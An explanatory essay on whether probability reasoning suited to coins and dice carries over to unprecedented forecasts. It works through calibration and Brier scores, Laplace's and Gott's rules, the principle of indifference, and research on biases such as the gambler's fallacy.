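# Do probability judgements that work for coin flips carry over to unprecedented forecasts?

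## What makes coin flips easy, and what an unprecedented question lacks

A probability judgement states how likely something is, usually as a percentage or a number between 0 and 1. The mathematical theory of probability grew out of games of chance, and most people still meet it through coins, dice and cards. A coin flip is the standard example of a chance setting, which has a known list of outcomes, a stable process and trials that anyone can repeat. Forecasters now also use probabilities for elections, epidemics and inventions, including events that have never happened before. Transfer means using a rule, skill or number from one kind of problem on another kind. Psychologists, statisticians and philosophers disagree about how well the habits people learn on coins transfer to unprecedented questions.

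What is the chance of at least seven heads in ten flips of a fair coin? And what is the chance that a technology nobody has built will exist in ten years?

The coin question has an exact answer. Ten flips can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, all equally likely. Of these, 120 contain exactly seven heads, 45 contain eight, 10 contain nine and one contains ten. That makes 176 sequences with at least seven heads, or about 17% of the total. Anyone can check this figure by flipping ten coins a few hundred times and counting how often at least seven land heads.

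People regularly answer the technology question, but no such calculation supports their answers, and they can disagree far more than they would about ten coins. A current example is when a quantum computer will be able to break the cryptography that today's computer security depends on. In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts and reported a chance of 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. The experts chose among broad categories, with the middle one running from 30% to 70%, so the ten-year average depends on whether their answers are read pessimistically or optimistically. The optimistic average was 34% a year earlier. Ivezic (2026), in a commentary also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, points out that six experts put the ten-year chance above 70%, while seven put it no higher than 5%.

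### The features of a chance setting

The coin question has a known outcome space, a complete list of what can happen. The blogger theviolethour uses poker to show why this matters in *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*. A player who knows the deck and the rules does well to calculate the odds of an opponent's hand. Someone who doesn't know what a card game is would do better to ask what is going on, since any probabilities at that stage would cover a badly confused set of possibilities. The quantum question has only two possible answers, yes and no, but the forecaster lacks a complete list of what could lead to each, such as the designs that might work and the obstacles that no engineer has met yet.

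The figure of 17% depends on symmetry as well as a list of outcomes, because heads and tails are equally likely only if the difference between the two faces has no effect on how the coin lands. The economist Frank Knight considered this a special kind of knowledge. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wrote that with a coin "we know in a positive sense that there is no reason" for one side to come up rather than the other. Knight conceded that a person who must bet in ignorance may have to treat two outcomes as equally likely, but that person lacks this knowledge. There is no such symmetry between a machine arriving and not arriving.

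A coin also behaves much the same from one day to the next, and people can check this by flipping it. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 flips by 48 people, using coins of 44 currencies and denominations. Heads came up 50.0% of the time. The coins landed on the side that had started face up 50.8% of the time, close to the 51% that a physical model of wobbling coins had predicted. An earlier series of 40,000 flips had left that prediction in doubt. Even for a coin, it took about 350,000 flips to establish a bias of less than one percentage point. Nobody can rerun the next ten years of quantum engineering, and the process changes over time because each laboratory result affects what the next team tries.

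Coin flips and unprecedented questions also differ in the feedback they provide. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, concluded that the quality of an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and on the expert's opportunity to learn its regularities. A coin lands within seconds, and the result is unambiguous. By contrast, a 1964 technology forecast predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast appears in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review of old predictions by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A forecaster who waits 27 years for a result that is still open to interpretation learns very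 little from it.

### Being unprecedented is a matter of degree

These features do not neatly separate coin flips from all other questions. Knight sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. One can calculate the odds of a perfect die without throwing it. To find the risk that a building will burn, an insurer has to count fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, and must make an estimate about a situation that has no close match. Yet Knight held that the difference between the insurer and the manufacturer is "a matter of degree only", because nothing is absolutely unique and one can always form a class of similar cases by accepting looser similarity.

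Forecasters now call such a class a reference class, meaning the past cases they treat as comparable to the present one. An outcome's base rate is how often it occurs in that class. If 3 in every 1,000 similar buildings burn in a year, the base rate is 0.3%.

Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, ranked questions in much the same order. Roulette was not uncertain in Keynes's sense, life expectancy was slightly uncertain, and the weather was moderately so. At the far end were the prospect of a European war and the obsolescence of a new invention, for which Keynes wrote that there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". Knight was less strict, and thought that some basis of comparison probably always exists, however poor. Some philosophers take a position between the two and allow an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities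 instead of a single number.

American elections fall in the middle of this scale, at a point that depends on the office. For the House of Representatives, Ebanks, Katz and King (2026), in *ElectIt*, could forecast 435 district races with a model that draws on every election result since 1946. Presidential elections offer far less data. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, compared a hypothetical forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time with a pundit who guesses by flipping a coin. The forecaster would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of holding the better record. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time would need 559 elections. Counting each state separately helps less than one might expect, because polling errors in one state tend to occur in others in the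 same year.

When doctors first identify a new virus, they have no record of its death rate. They can estimate it from related viruses, but it is hard to know which ones to use. A new coronavirus is related both to the coronaviruses that cause common colds and to the one that caused the deadly SARS outbreak of 2003, and these suggest very different death rates. Data from the first patients soon begin to improve the estimate, so the question gradually stops being unprecedented.

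A first-of-its-kind machine has less similar precedents, and the outcome takes longer to learn. Bartoš and colleagues mention that in 1903 a coin flip determined which of the Wright brothers would attempt the first flight. Each brother had a 50% chance of winning. To estimate the chance that the aeroplane would fly, an observer could have counted earlier powered machines, which had mostly failed, or the brothers' own gliders, which had flown well, but had no basis in either record for choosing between them.

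### How to score a probability

No single outcome makes a 70% forecast right or wrong, so forecasts are scored in collections. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen. Both overconfidence and underconfidence are failures of calibration. Ebanks and colleagues explain that if the favourites in their model had never lost, the model's probabilities would have been underconfident.

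Resolution is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. The Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

The table below follows two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben, through the same ten questions.

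| Question | Outcome | Anna's forecast | Squared gap | Ben's forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 80% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 80% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 80% | 0.64 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 20% | 0.64 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 |
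| 9 | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Brier score | | | 0.16 | | 0.25 |

Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated. Four of the five events Anna put at 80% happened, as did one of the five she put at 20%. Ben put all ten events at 50%, and five happened. Anna's forecasts would help a good deal in deciding which of the ten events to prepare for, but Ben's would be useless because they only repeat the base rate.

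Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, express the difference as a sum:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

The calibration score is the average squared difference between each stated probability and how often events given that probability happened. It is 0 for both Anna and Ben. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among events given the same forecast. It equals the base rate times one minus the base rate, minus the resolution. For Ben, that is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.25. The frequencies in Anna's two groups, 80% and 20%, each differ from the base rate by 0.3, so her resolution is 0.3² = 0.09 and her refinement score is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

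Suppose a third forecaster, Clara, sorts the questions exactly as Anna does but says 100% and 0% instead of 80% and 20%. She is badly overconfident, with a calibration score of 0.04. Her Brier score is 0.20, which is worse than Anna's but still better than Ben's.

A low Brier score can also be misleading. If an event happens in 2% of cases, a forecaster who says 2% every time scores 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, without knowing anything about any particular case. It therefore makes sense to compare a forecaster's score with the score from always forecasting the base rate.

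Calibration is an even weaker sign of expertise than Ben's example suggests. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 theorem of Foster and Vohra showing that a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can follow a procedure that guarantees long-run calibration, whatever the weather does. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) also concludes that calibration alone cannot distinguish expertise from an uninformative procedure. Foster and Hart add a simple way to improve miscalibrated forecasts, which is to replace each forecast of, say, 70% with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster said 70%. This method needs earlier forecasts with known outcomes. For a question that stands alone, the only such forecasts are the forecaster's answers to other questions, and using them assumes that the record carries over.

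A single outcome is weak evidence of which forecast was better, as the midterm elections of November 2026 show. Stanton (2026) gathered the final forecasts in *Who will win the midterms?*. *The Economist* gave Democrats a 94% chance of taking the House, and Decision Desk HQ gave them 84%. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are about 0.004 and 0.026 if the Democrats win, and about 0.88 and 0.71 if the Republicans win. A smaller gap is a better score, so *The Economist* would score better 84% of the time even if the true chance of a Democratic win were exactly the 84% that Decision Desk HQ gave.

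### What might carry over, and how one could tell

Someone who goes from predicting coin flips to forecasting quantum computing might reuse the rules for calculating with probabilities, the skill of matching confidence to accuracy, or particular numbers such as base rates. If one of these still works, that is weak evidence that the others will.

Some rules of probability hold for any question. The chances of yes and no must add up to 100%, and a machine cannot be more likely to arrive within ten years than within fifteen. Other rules hold only under certain conditions. Suppose a candidate has an even chance in each of ten states. If the states behave like ten separate coins, the chance of winning at least seven is the same 17% as before. If one shared swing decides all ten, the candidate wins either every state or none, and the chance is 50%. Both calculations are correct, but which one applies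 depends on whether the states are independent. Laplace's rule of succession, which turns a run of past trials into a probability for the next one, likewise requires exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the trials makes no difference. Mathematics can establish when a rule applies, but it takes an experiment to find out whether people who learned the rule on coins use it elsewhere. Such an experiment would train one group and not another, give both a problem that looks nothing like a coin flip, and compare how well they apply the rule where its conditions hold and avoid it where they fail.

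Evidence that a forecaster is calibrated has to come from scored forecasts. Knight noticed that one can collect a person's past judgements "in all sorts of situations" instead of collecting similar situations, and that people rely on such records constantly. He added that this trust is usually limited to a more or less defined field. The direct test is therefore a large set of resolved forecasts on the new kind of question, where the forecaster should be calibrated and also beat the base rate. If those questions will not resolve for decades, the evidence has to be indirect. In that case, theviolethour would want good calibration on near-term questions, an understanding of what produces it, and a reason to think that similar forces drive the distant events.

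A base rate depends heavily on the cases it came from. In the coin experiment, one person's coins landed on their starting side 60.1% of the time, while many other people's stayed close to 50%, so the average of 50.8% would have been a poor forecast for that person. Anyone who applies a base rate to a new case needs reason to think that whatever produced the frequency in the old cases is also at work in the new one. A fair test would fix the reference class before the outcomes are known, then compare its forecasts with those from rival classes. Choosing the class afterwards proves little, because a loose enough standard of similarity will nearly always produce one that fits.

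## What the mathematics of chance devices assumes

The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli proposed applying the mathematics of games to the rest of life in *Ars Conjectandi* ("The Art of Conjecturing"), published posthumously in 1713. Its last part is available in English as *On the Law of Large Numbers* (2005). Bernoulli noted that the inventors of games designed them so that players could count the ways of winning and losing, but nobody can count the diseases that might kill a person or the causes that change the weather. In such cases, he proposed estimating the chances from past outcomes. If 200 out of 300 men of the same age and constitution as a man named Titius died within ten years, he reasoned, then Titius is twice as likely to die in the next ten years as to survive them.

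To justify this step, Bernoulli imagined an urn containing 3,000 white pebbles and 2,000 black ones. Someone who doesn't know these numbers draws a pebble, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats. Bernoulli proved that the observed share of white pebbles can be made as likely as we like to fall close to the true share of 60%, given enough draws. Mathematicians now call this the law of large numbers. Modern methods show that after about 6,500 draws, the observed share is a thousand times more likely to lie between 58% and 62% than outside that range. Bernoulli then replaced the urn with the air or the human body, which he thought contained the sources of weather and disease much as the urn contains pebbles.

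Bernoulli had already described the plan to the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz in an October 1703 letter, published in their *Correspondence Regarding the Art of Conjecturing*. Leibniz was not convinced, and replied that nature has habits but they hold only in general. "New diseases continually inundate the human race", he wrote, so no number of recorded deaths can determine what people will die of in future. He compared the problem to plotting the path of a comet, where infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of observed positions but lead to different positions afterwards.

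Bernoulli answered that if diseases multiply, one has to make new observations, just as one would have to draw again from an urn whose contents had changed. He pointed out that a fifth observation of the comet rules out every curve that fits the first four but misses the fifth. He admitted, though, that any such conclusion would be flimsy without assuming that nature follows simple curves.

Drawing again works well for an insurer, who receives new death records every year and can discard the old ones. It helps a forecaster less, because a forecaster needs to know now whether the urn's contents will change later. Bernoulli's theorem gives the number of draws needed if the contents stay the same, but no number of past draws can prove that they will.

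### The principle of indifference

Unlike Bernoulli's method, which needs many observations, the principle of indifference requires none. It assigns equal probability to outcomes when nothing favours one over another. If a prize is behind one of three doors and there is no clue which, each door has a probability of 1/3.

The problem arises when the outcomes form a continuous range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives an example adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long. What is the chance that a cube has a side of at most 1/2 foot?

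- By length, the sides run from 0 to 1 foot, and 1/2 foot is halfway along the range. The chance is 1/2.
- By area, the faces run from 0 to 1 square foot. A side of 1/2 foot gives a face of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 square foot, so the chance is 1/4.
- By volume, the cubes run from 0 to 1 cubic foot. A side of 1/2 foot gives a volume of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 cubic foot, so the chance is 1/8.

All three calculations are about the same cubes, and the question gives no reason to prefer one of them. Anyone who treats equal ranges of length as equally likely has to treat equal ranges of volume as unequally likely.

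The same thing happens with forecasts of when a project will finish. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a project will take between 10 and 40 years, and wants the chance that it takes at most 16. Spreading the probability evenly over the 30-year range gives 6/30, or 20%. But the forecaster could equally well spread it evenly over the project's possible speeds, which range from 2.5% of the work per year (if it takes 40 years) to 10% (if it takes 10). Finishing within 16 years requires a speed of at least 6.25% per year, which is halfway between the two, so this method gives 50%.

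Questions with a short list of answers have a similar problem, because the probabilities depend on how one divides the possibilities into answers. If the answers are that a machine will exist or that it won't, each gets 1/2. If there are two rival designs and the answers are "the first design works first", "the second design works first" and "neither works", the probability that the machine will exist is 2/3.

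Physicists have had to find out by experiment which cases are equally likely. Suppose each of two particles can be in either of two states. If we count the particles separately, there are four arrangements, and the particles share a state in two of them. Treating the four as equally likely makes the chance of sharing 1/2. If we count only how many particles are in each state, there are three arrangements, and treating those as equally likely makes the chance 2/3, which is correct for photons. Electrons cannot share a state, so for them the chance is 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no known particles follow the first count, which is the one we would use for coin flips.

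The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by requiring that two problems get the same probabilities whenever a person has the same knowledge about both. Changing the unit of measurement, for example, should not change the answer. Sometimes this requirement leaves only one possible distribution. For the project forecast, it suggests giving equal probability to equal ratios, so that 10–20 years is as likely as 20–40. The chance of finishing within 16 years is then 34%, whether one works with years or with speeds. The cubes are harder because sides between 1/2 and 1 foot would be as likely as sides between 1/4 and 1/2, or between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on without end, and infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 100%.

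Critics object that the principle extracts information from ignorance. Its defenders reply that any unequal assignment would imply knowledge that the person doesn't have. They have a good case with the three doors, but with the cubes and the project, "equal" has no meaning until someone chooses what to measure, and that choice can more than double the answer. Some critics therefore say that a person in complete ignorance should hold an imprecise credence, perhaps one spanning 0 to 100%, or no credence at all.

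### The rule of succession

Bernoulli's theorem starts from an urn with known contents and describes the draws, whereas a forecaster has the draws and wants to know the contents. Oscar Sheynin, who translated Bernoulli, credits the English clergyman Thomas Bayes with being the first to see that these are different problems. Inferring the contents from the draws requires a prior, a set of probabilities that a person holds before seeing any results. Laplace's rule of succession uses a form of indifference as its prior and combines it with a record of past trials.

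*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell, 1992) sets out the two assumptions behind the rule. The first is a uniform prior, which means that before any trials, every possible number of successes is equally likely. The second is exchangeability, which means that all sequences with the same number of successes are equally likely.

For example, three trials can produce 0, 1, 2 or 3 successes, and the uniform prior gives each number a chance of 1/4. (Three flips of a fair coin would give 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8.) A single success can come first, second or third, and by exchangeability these three sequences are equally likely, so each has a chance of 1/12. If the first two trials fail, the only sequences left are three failures, with a chance of 1/4, and two failures followed by a success, with a chance of 1/12. The first is three times as likely as the second, so the chance that the third trial succeeds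 is 1/4. Laplace's formula, (s+1)/(n+2), gives the same answer for s = 0 successes in n = 2 trials.

The same reasoning covers longer horizons. Before any trials, the chance that the first n all fail is 1/(n+1), because zero is one of n+1 equally likely numbers of successes. The chance that the first n+m all fail is 1/(n+m+1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next m trials fail, given that n have failed already, which is (n+1)/(n+m+1). The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is therefore:

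m/(n+m+1)

Suppose researchers have tried and failed for 70 years to build a certain machine. An estimate of the chance that they will build it in the next ten years depends on what counts as a trial.

| What counts as a trial | Failures so far (n) | Trials in the next ten years (m) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year since research began | 70 | 10 | 12.3% |
| Each month since research began | 840 | 120 | 12.5% |
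| Each year since a new method appeared ten years ago | 10 | 10 | 47.6% |
| Each 1% of all the effort so far, if the next decade holds as much effort again | 100 | 100 | 49.8% |

Switching from years to months barely changes the forecast here, but it would have changed it a great deal at the start. With no record, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year if trials are yearly, and 12/13, or 92%, if they are monthly. Tom Davidson, who adapted the rule to forecast AI for Open Philanthropy, considered even 50% on the first trial implausibly high. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes modifying the rule so that its forecasts don't depend on the unit of time. As trials get shorter, the original formula approaches m/(n+m), which is 12.5% in this example.

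There is no similar fix for the start date or the measure of effort, and changing these moves the answer from about 12% to about 50%. To choose a start date and a measure of effort, a forecaster has to judge which attempts are alike enough to be exchangeable. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that an endless exchangeable series of successes and failures is equivalent to repeated flips of one coin whose bias is fixed but unknown. Applying the rule to calendar years therefore treats every year of research as another flip of the same coin.

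This assumption is hard to believe for research, because teams learn from failure. Two failures followed by a success should therefore be more likely than a success followed by two failures. Counting effort instead of years allows for growing budgets, but it still treats the first unit of effort as no less likely to succeed than the last. If one discovery would make all later attempts much easier, past failures are weak evidence about what happens after it.

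The uniform prior also gives a run of failures zero probability of lasting forever, because m/(n+m+1) approaches 100% as m grows. After 70 years of failed attempts, the rule would assign the same 12% to a perpetual-motion machine as to a machine that breaks no law of physics. A forecaster who thinks something might be impossible needs a prior that puts some probability on a success rate of exactly zero.

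Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* makes a similar criticism of Laplace's best-known example, the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace calculated odds of about 1.8 million to one from 5,000 years of daily sunrises. But even in his day, "the sun always rises" deserved a higher prior probability than any particular lower rate, such as sunrise on 83% of days. Anyone who understands why the sun rises has even less reason to start with a uniform prior.

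### Gott's rule for how long things last

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that, under the rule, a run that has lasted N days has a 50% chance of lasting at least another N+1. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached nearly the same conclusion without mentioning trials. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that because nothing was special about the timing of his visit, there was a 50% chance that the visit came in the middle half of the Wall's existence. At the start of that half, the Wall would have three times its age left, or 24 years, and at the end it would have a third of its age left, or two years and eight months. The Wall came down 20 years after his visit.

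To get a 95% interval, Gott used the middle 95% of a thing's existence, which leaves out 1/40 at each end. At the start of this stretch, 1/40 of the total has passed and 39/40 is still to come, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end of it the proportions are reversed, and the future is 1/39 as long as the past. With 95% probability, then:

past/39 < future < 39 × past

More generally, the chance that the future is at least Y times as long as the past is 1/(1+Y). In the example of the machine, researchers have gone 70 years without success, and another ten years is 1/7 of that. The chance that the wait lasts at least ten more years is therefore 1/(1 + 1/7) = 7/8, so the chance of success within ten years is 12.5%. The rule of succession gives the same figure when the trials are very short, so the result again depends on the year from which one starts counting.

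Gott applied the argument to humanity in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old. Dividing and multiplying that age by 39 gives a 95% chance that humans will survive for between another 5,100 and 7.8 million years.

The rule has had some success. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) followed up 44 plays and musicals that were running in New York on the day the 1993 paper came out. Forty had closed, all within their 95% intervals. It also followed up 313 world leaders who were in power that day. Of the 312 cases that had been decided, 295 (94.6%) fell within the intervals. These intervals are very wide, with an upper limit 1,521 times the lower one. For Gott, then aged 46, the interval for remaining life ran from 1.2 years to 1,806 years.

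The physicist Carlton Caves thought that Gott's rule had to be wrong because it ignores everything except age. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he imagined meeting a woman by chance on her 50th birthday. Gott's rule gives her a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150.

Caves argued that the mistake lies in how Gott's rule treats learning the present age. In another of Caves's examples, a prisoner knows that gas will fill the room 30 minutes after a timer starts, and wakes to find it running. Before looking at the timer, the prisoner may well be equally likely to be at any point in the 30 minutes. If it shows that 20 minutes have passed, exactly ten remain, yet Gott's rule would still give a 50% chance of another 20 minutes or more. One should instead start with a prior for the total duration, rule out every duration shorter than the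 present age, and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. Whether one arrived at a random moment makes no further difference.

In 1999 Caves also offered Gott a bet on each of the six dogs over ten years old on a list of 24 belonging to people in his department. He would bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. By Gott's rule each dog had a 50% chance, so his expected gain from the six bets was $3,000. Gott declined. Caves (2008) reported in *Predicting future duration from present age* that all six dogs had died and that he would have won every bet.

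Gott replied that the oldest dogs are special by definition, and that the rule applies to a random dog or to all 24 together. He expected at least 22 of the 24 to fall within their 95% intervals. Both claims can be true. In a large group of dogs chosen without regard to age, about half will be in the first half of their lives, so saying "50%" for every dog is well calibrated. The forecasts are far too low for puppies and far too high for old dogs, but these errors cancel out. Like the forecaster Ben's 50% for every question, though, the forecasts are useless for telling dogs apart. Someone asking about a particular dog or species knows its age and wants a forecast that takes account of what that age means.

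Caves also showed that Gott's rule is correct for something of known age only if its chance of lasting beyond any given age is inversely proportional to that age. Something that has lasted a minute then has a 50% chance of reaching two minutes, and something that has lasted 1,000 years has a 50% chance of reaching 2,000. Such a thing has no typical lifespan, whereas dogs and most human activities do. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won baseball's World Series for a century, and under Gott's rule they had a 50% chance of waiting at least another 99 years. Giving all 30 clubs an equal chance each year makes that probability 3.5%. Players and owners change many times in a century, so there was little reason to expect the wait to last another one, and it ended in 2016.

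Gott replied that he had not assumed there was no time scale, only that he didn't know what it was. He considered this unavoidable for humanity, since nobody has records of how long other intelligent species last. The dispute about human survival therefore depends on whether any available record is relevant. Gott also calculated a forecast that treats humans as a typical mammal species. Such species last two million years on average, which gives a 95% interval from 50,000 to 7.4 million years. The upper limit is close to that of Gott's rule, but the lower limit is about ten times as high. Based on the mammal record, the chance of extinction within 5,100 years is about 0.25%, compared with 2.5% under Gott's rule. The mammal record may be too reassuring because it doesn't include dangers that humans create for themselves. But the tenfold difference shows how much of the near-term risk in Gott's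 forecast comes from the choice of prior.

### Outcomes nobody has listed

Leibniz's point about new diseases raises a further difficulty, because one can give a low probability to an outcome on a list but not to an outcome that nobody has thought of. Zabell distinguishes this from the case of an event that someone has considered and judged impossible. A traveller in unfamiliar country who expects to see crows may come across a giant panda without ever having imagined such an animal, and so have no earlier belief about pandas to revise.

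The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a solution in 1838, which was to add one more category for "something new". If t types are known beforehand and there have been N observations, the chance that the next one is of a new type is:

1/(N+t+1)

Suppose a clerk starts with a list of 20 causes of death and has recorded 979 deaths. The chance that the next death has a cause never seen or listed before is 1/1,000.

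Zabell describes an urn that produces these probabilities. It starts with one black ball and a ball of a different colour for each known type. Whenever someone draws a coloured ball, they return it with another of the same colour, and if they draw the black ball, they return it with a ball of a new colour. Common types become more common, and there is always some chance of a new one.

De Morgan gave no justification for the rule, but Zabell found one in J. F. C. Kingman's work from the 1970s. Without having heard of pandas, the traveller can't give a probability to "the third animal will be a panda", but can give one to "the third animal will be the same kind as the first". Patterns of repetition can have probabilities even when the types have no names. If the order of the observations doesn't affect the probability of a pattern, one can build a theory much like de Finetti's. A particular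 prior, which plays the same role as the uniform prior in Laplace's rule, then leads to De Morgan's rule. Under this rule, if the traveller starts with no list of kinds, the first three animals have a 1/3 chance of all being the same kind, a 1/6 chance of all being different, and a 1/2 chance of including exactly two of a kind.

The mathematics doesn't determine how heavily to weight the black ball. If it counts as ten balls instead of one, the chance that the clerk meets a new cause of death rises from 0.1% to about 1%. Observations can help to set the weight. While breaking codes during the Second World War, Alan Turing realised that the number of types seen only once or twice gives information about the types not yet seen. His assistant I. J. Good later published a method based on this idea. If a traveller has seen 100 animals, and eight of them were the only one of their kind seen, the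 chance that the next animal is of a new kind is about 8%. Statisticians have used related methods to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never wrote down.

Probability theory can therefore be used to estimate only how often the unforeseen occurs. Schipper makes the same distinction in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*. A person can have beliefs in advance about whether something new will turn up and how common the unknown types will be, but not about any particular unknown type. The clerk's 1 in 1,000 doesn't indicate whether a new disease will be mild or deadly. Even the first case is little evidence of how common the disease will be. Richard Price, who published Bayes's essay after Bayes's death, argued that the first appearance of an event shows only that the event is possible.

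Estimates of how often new types appear also depend on exchangeability. Under De Morgan's rule, new types become steadily rarer. Starting with no known types, a thousand observations produce about seven on average, and a million produce only about 14. This suits a traveller in a forest whose animals were all there before the journey began, because each new sighting leaves fewer kinds to find. But Leibniz was describing diseases that keep arriving. Zabell mentions a 1973 model by the philosopher Theo Kuipers that would fit these better, because its rate of novelty does not fall to zero. An invention is more like a new disease than an undiscovered animal, because it doesn't exist while the earlier observations are being made. To estimate how often such things appear, a forecaster has to decide whether the process that creates them will keep its present pace, and a count of the types seen so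 far cannot settle that.

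## How well people judge chance devices, and whether the same errors appear elsewhere

People usually judge chances by feel and rarely use a formula like Laplace's. Psychologists have tested these judgements since the 1950s. Coins, cards and urns suit these tests because an experimenter can calculate the right answer and compare it with what people say. People make large, systematic errors even with these devices. Some of the errors also appear in betting markets and in judgements about other people, but the most famous one hardly occurs away from devices like coins.

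### Streaks

After a fair coin has landed heads five times in a row, many people feel that tails is due, although the chance of tails is still 50%. This is the gambler's fallacy. Some people make a similar mistake when they think six flips are more likely to come out as HTHTTH than as HHHHHH, although each sequence has a 1 in 64 chance.

In 1971 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman traced such errors to a belief in a "law of small numbers", that even a small sample should look like the population it comes from. The name is a play on Bernoulli's law of large numbers, under which a nearly even split of heads and tails can be expected only over many flips. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, favour a version by the economist Matthew Rabin. In Rabin's model, people think of flips as if they were drawing from a small urn and not putting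 anything back. If the urn starts with five heads and five tails, three heads in a row leave two heads and five tails, so the chance of tails next is 5/7, or 71%.

Rao and Hastie ran six experiments to find out when people expect a streak to end. Participants saw sequences of eight outcomes and predicted the next one. The source was a random mechanical device, a person pursuing a goal or a financial market, and only some participants knew its base rate. In nearly every condition, the longer a streak had lasted, the more strongly people expected it to continue. They tended to expect a reversal only when the source was a random device with a known, fixed rate of 50%.

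The gambler's fallacy therefore seems to be confined mainly to coins and similar devices. When the base rate is unknown, expecting a streak to continue is usually reasonable, because the streak is evidence about the rate. After one failure followed by seven successes, the rule of succession gives an 80% chance of another success. It would be a mistake to apply the correct lesson about coins here, that past flips make no difference to the next one.

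### Bookbags and poker chips

Forecasters spend much of their time revising probabilities as news arrives. Psychologists have studied this skill with the bookbag-and-poker-chip experiment. An experimenter has two bags of poker chips, one with 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other with the proportions reversed. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, returning each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Participants then estimate the chance that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

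- Before the draws, the two bags are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1.
- A red chip is 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the other. Each red chip therefore multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3.
- The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, which leaves odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6 to 1.
- The probability is 29.6/30.6, or about 97%.

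Ward Edwards, the psychologist who led much of this research, reported in 1968 that people typically answer between 70% and 80%. An answer of 70% would be right after a single red chip. People revise in the right direction but far too little, a tendency Edwards called conservatism.

In a 2019 review of errors in probabilistic reasoning, the economist Daniel Benjamin concluded that "underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias". Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that the evidence behind that conclusion didn't cover weaker signals. Benjamin's review lists more than 500 sets of experimental conditions, from 21 papers, in which people saw evidence of this simple two-sided kind, and none used evidence weaker than a chip from a bag with a 60–40 split.

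### How extreme the evidence is, and how much of it there is

Conservatism seems to contradict the law of small numbers, under which people read too much into a few observations. Griffin and Tversky proposed one explanation for both in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (2012, first published in 1992). They distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how reliable it is). In a series of coin flips, the strength is the proportion of heads and the weight is the number of flips. People respond a great deal to strength and too little to weight.

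Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, illustrate the idea with a coin that is biased 70–30 in an unknown direction. One person sees 4 heads in 5 flips, and another sees 32 heads in 60. The 4 out of 5 looks more convincing because 80% is further from an even split than 53%. The calculation is the same as for the poker chips, so only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails matters. In the short series the difference is three, which gives odds of (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1, and a 93% probability that the coin favours heads. In the long series the difference is four, and the probability is 97%.

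If Griffin and Tversky are right, people should be too cautious when samples are large and proportions are moderate, and overconfident when samples are small and proportions are extreme. Edwards's participants usually saw samples of the first kind. Tversky (1990) gives an example of the second kind from science in *Decision Under Conflict*, a report on this research. When researchers judge whether an experiment would give the same result if repeated, they pay close attention to the size of the effect and too little to the size of the sample.

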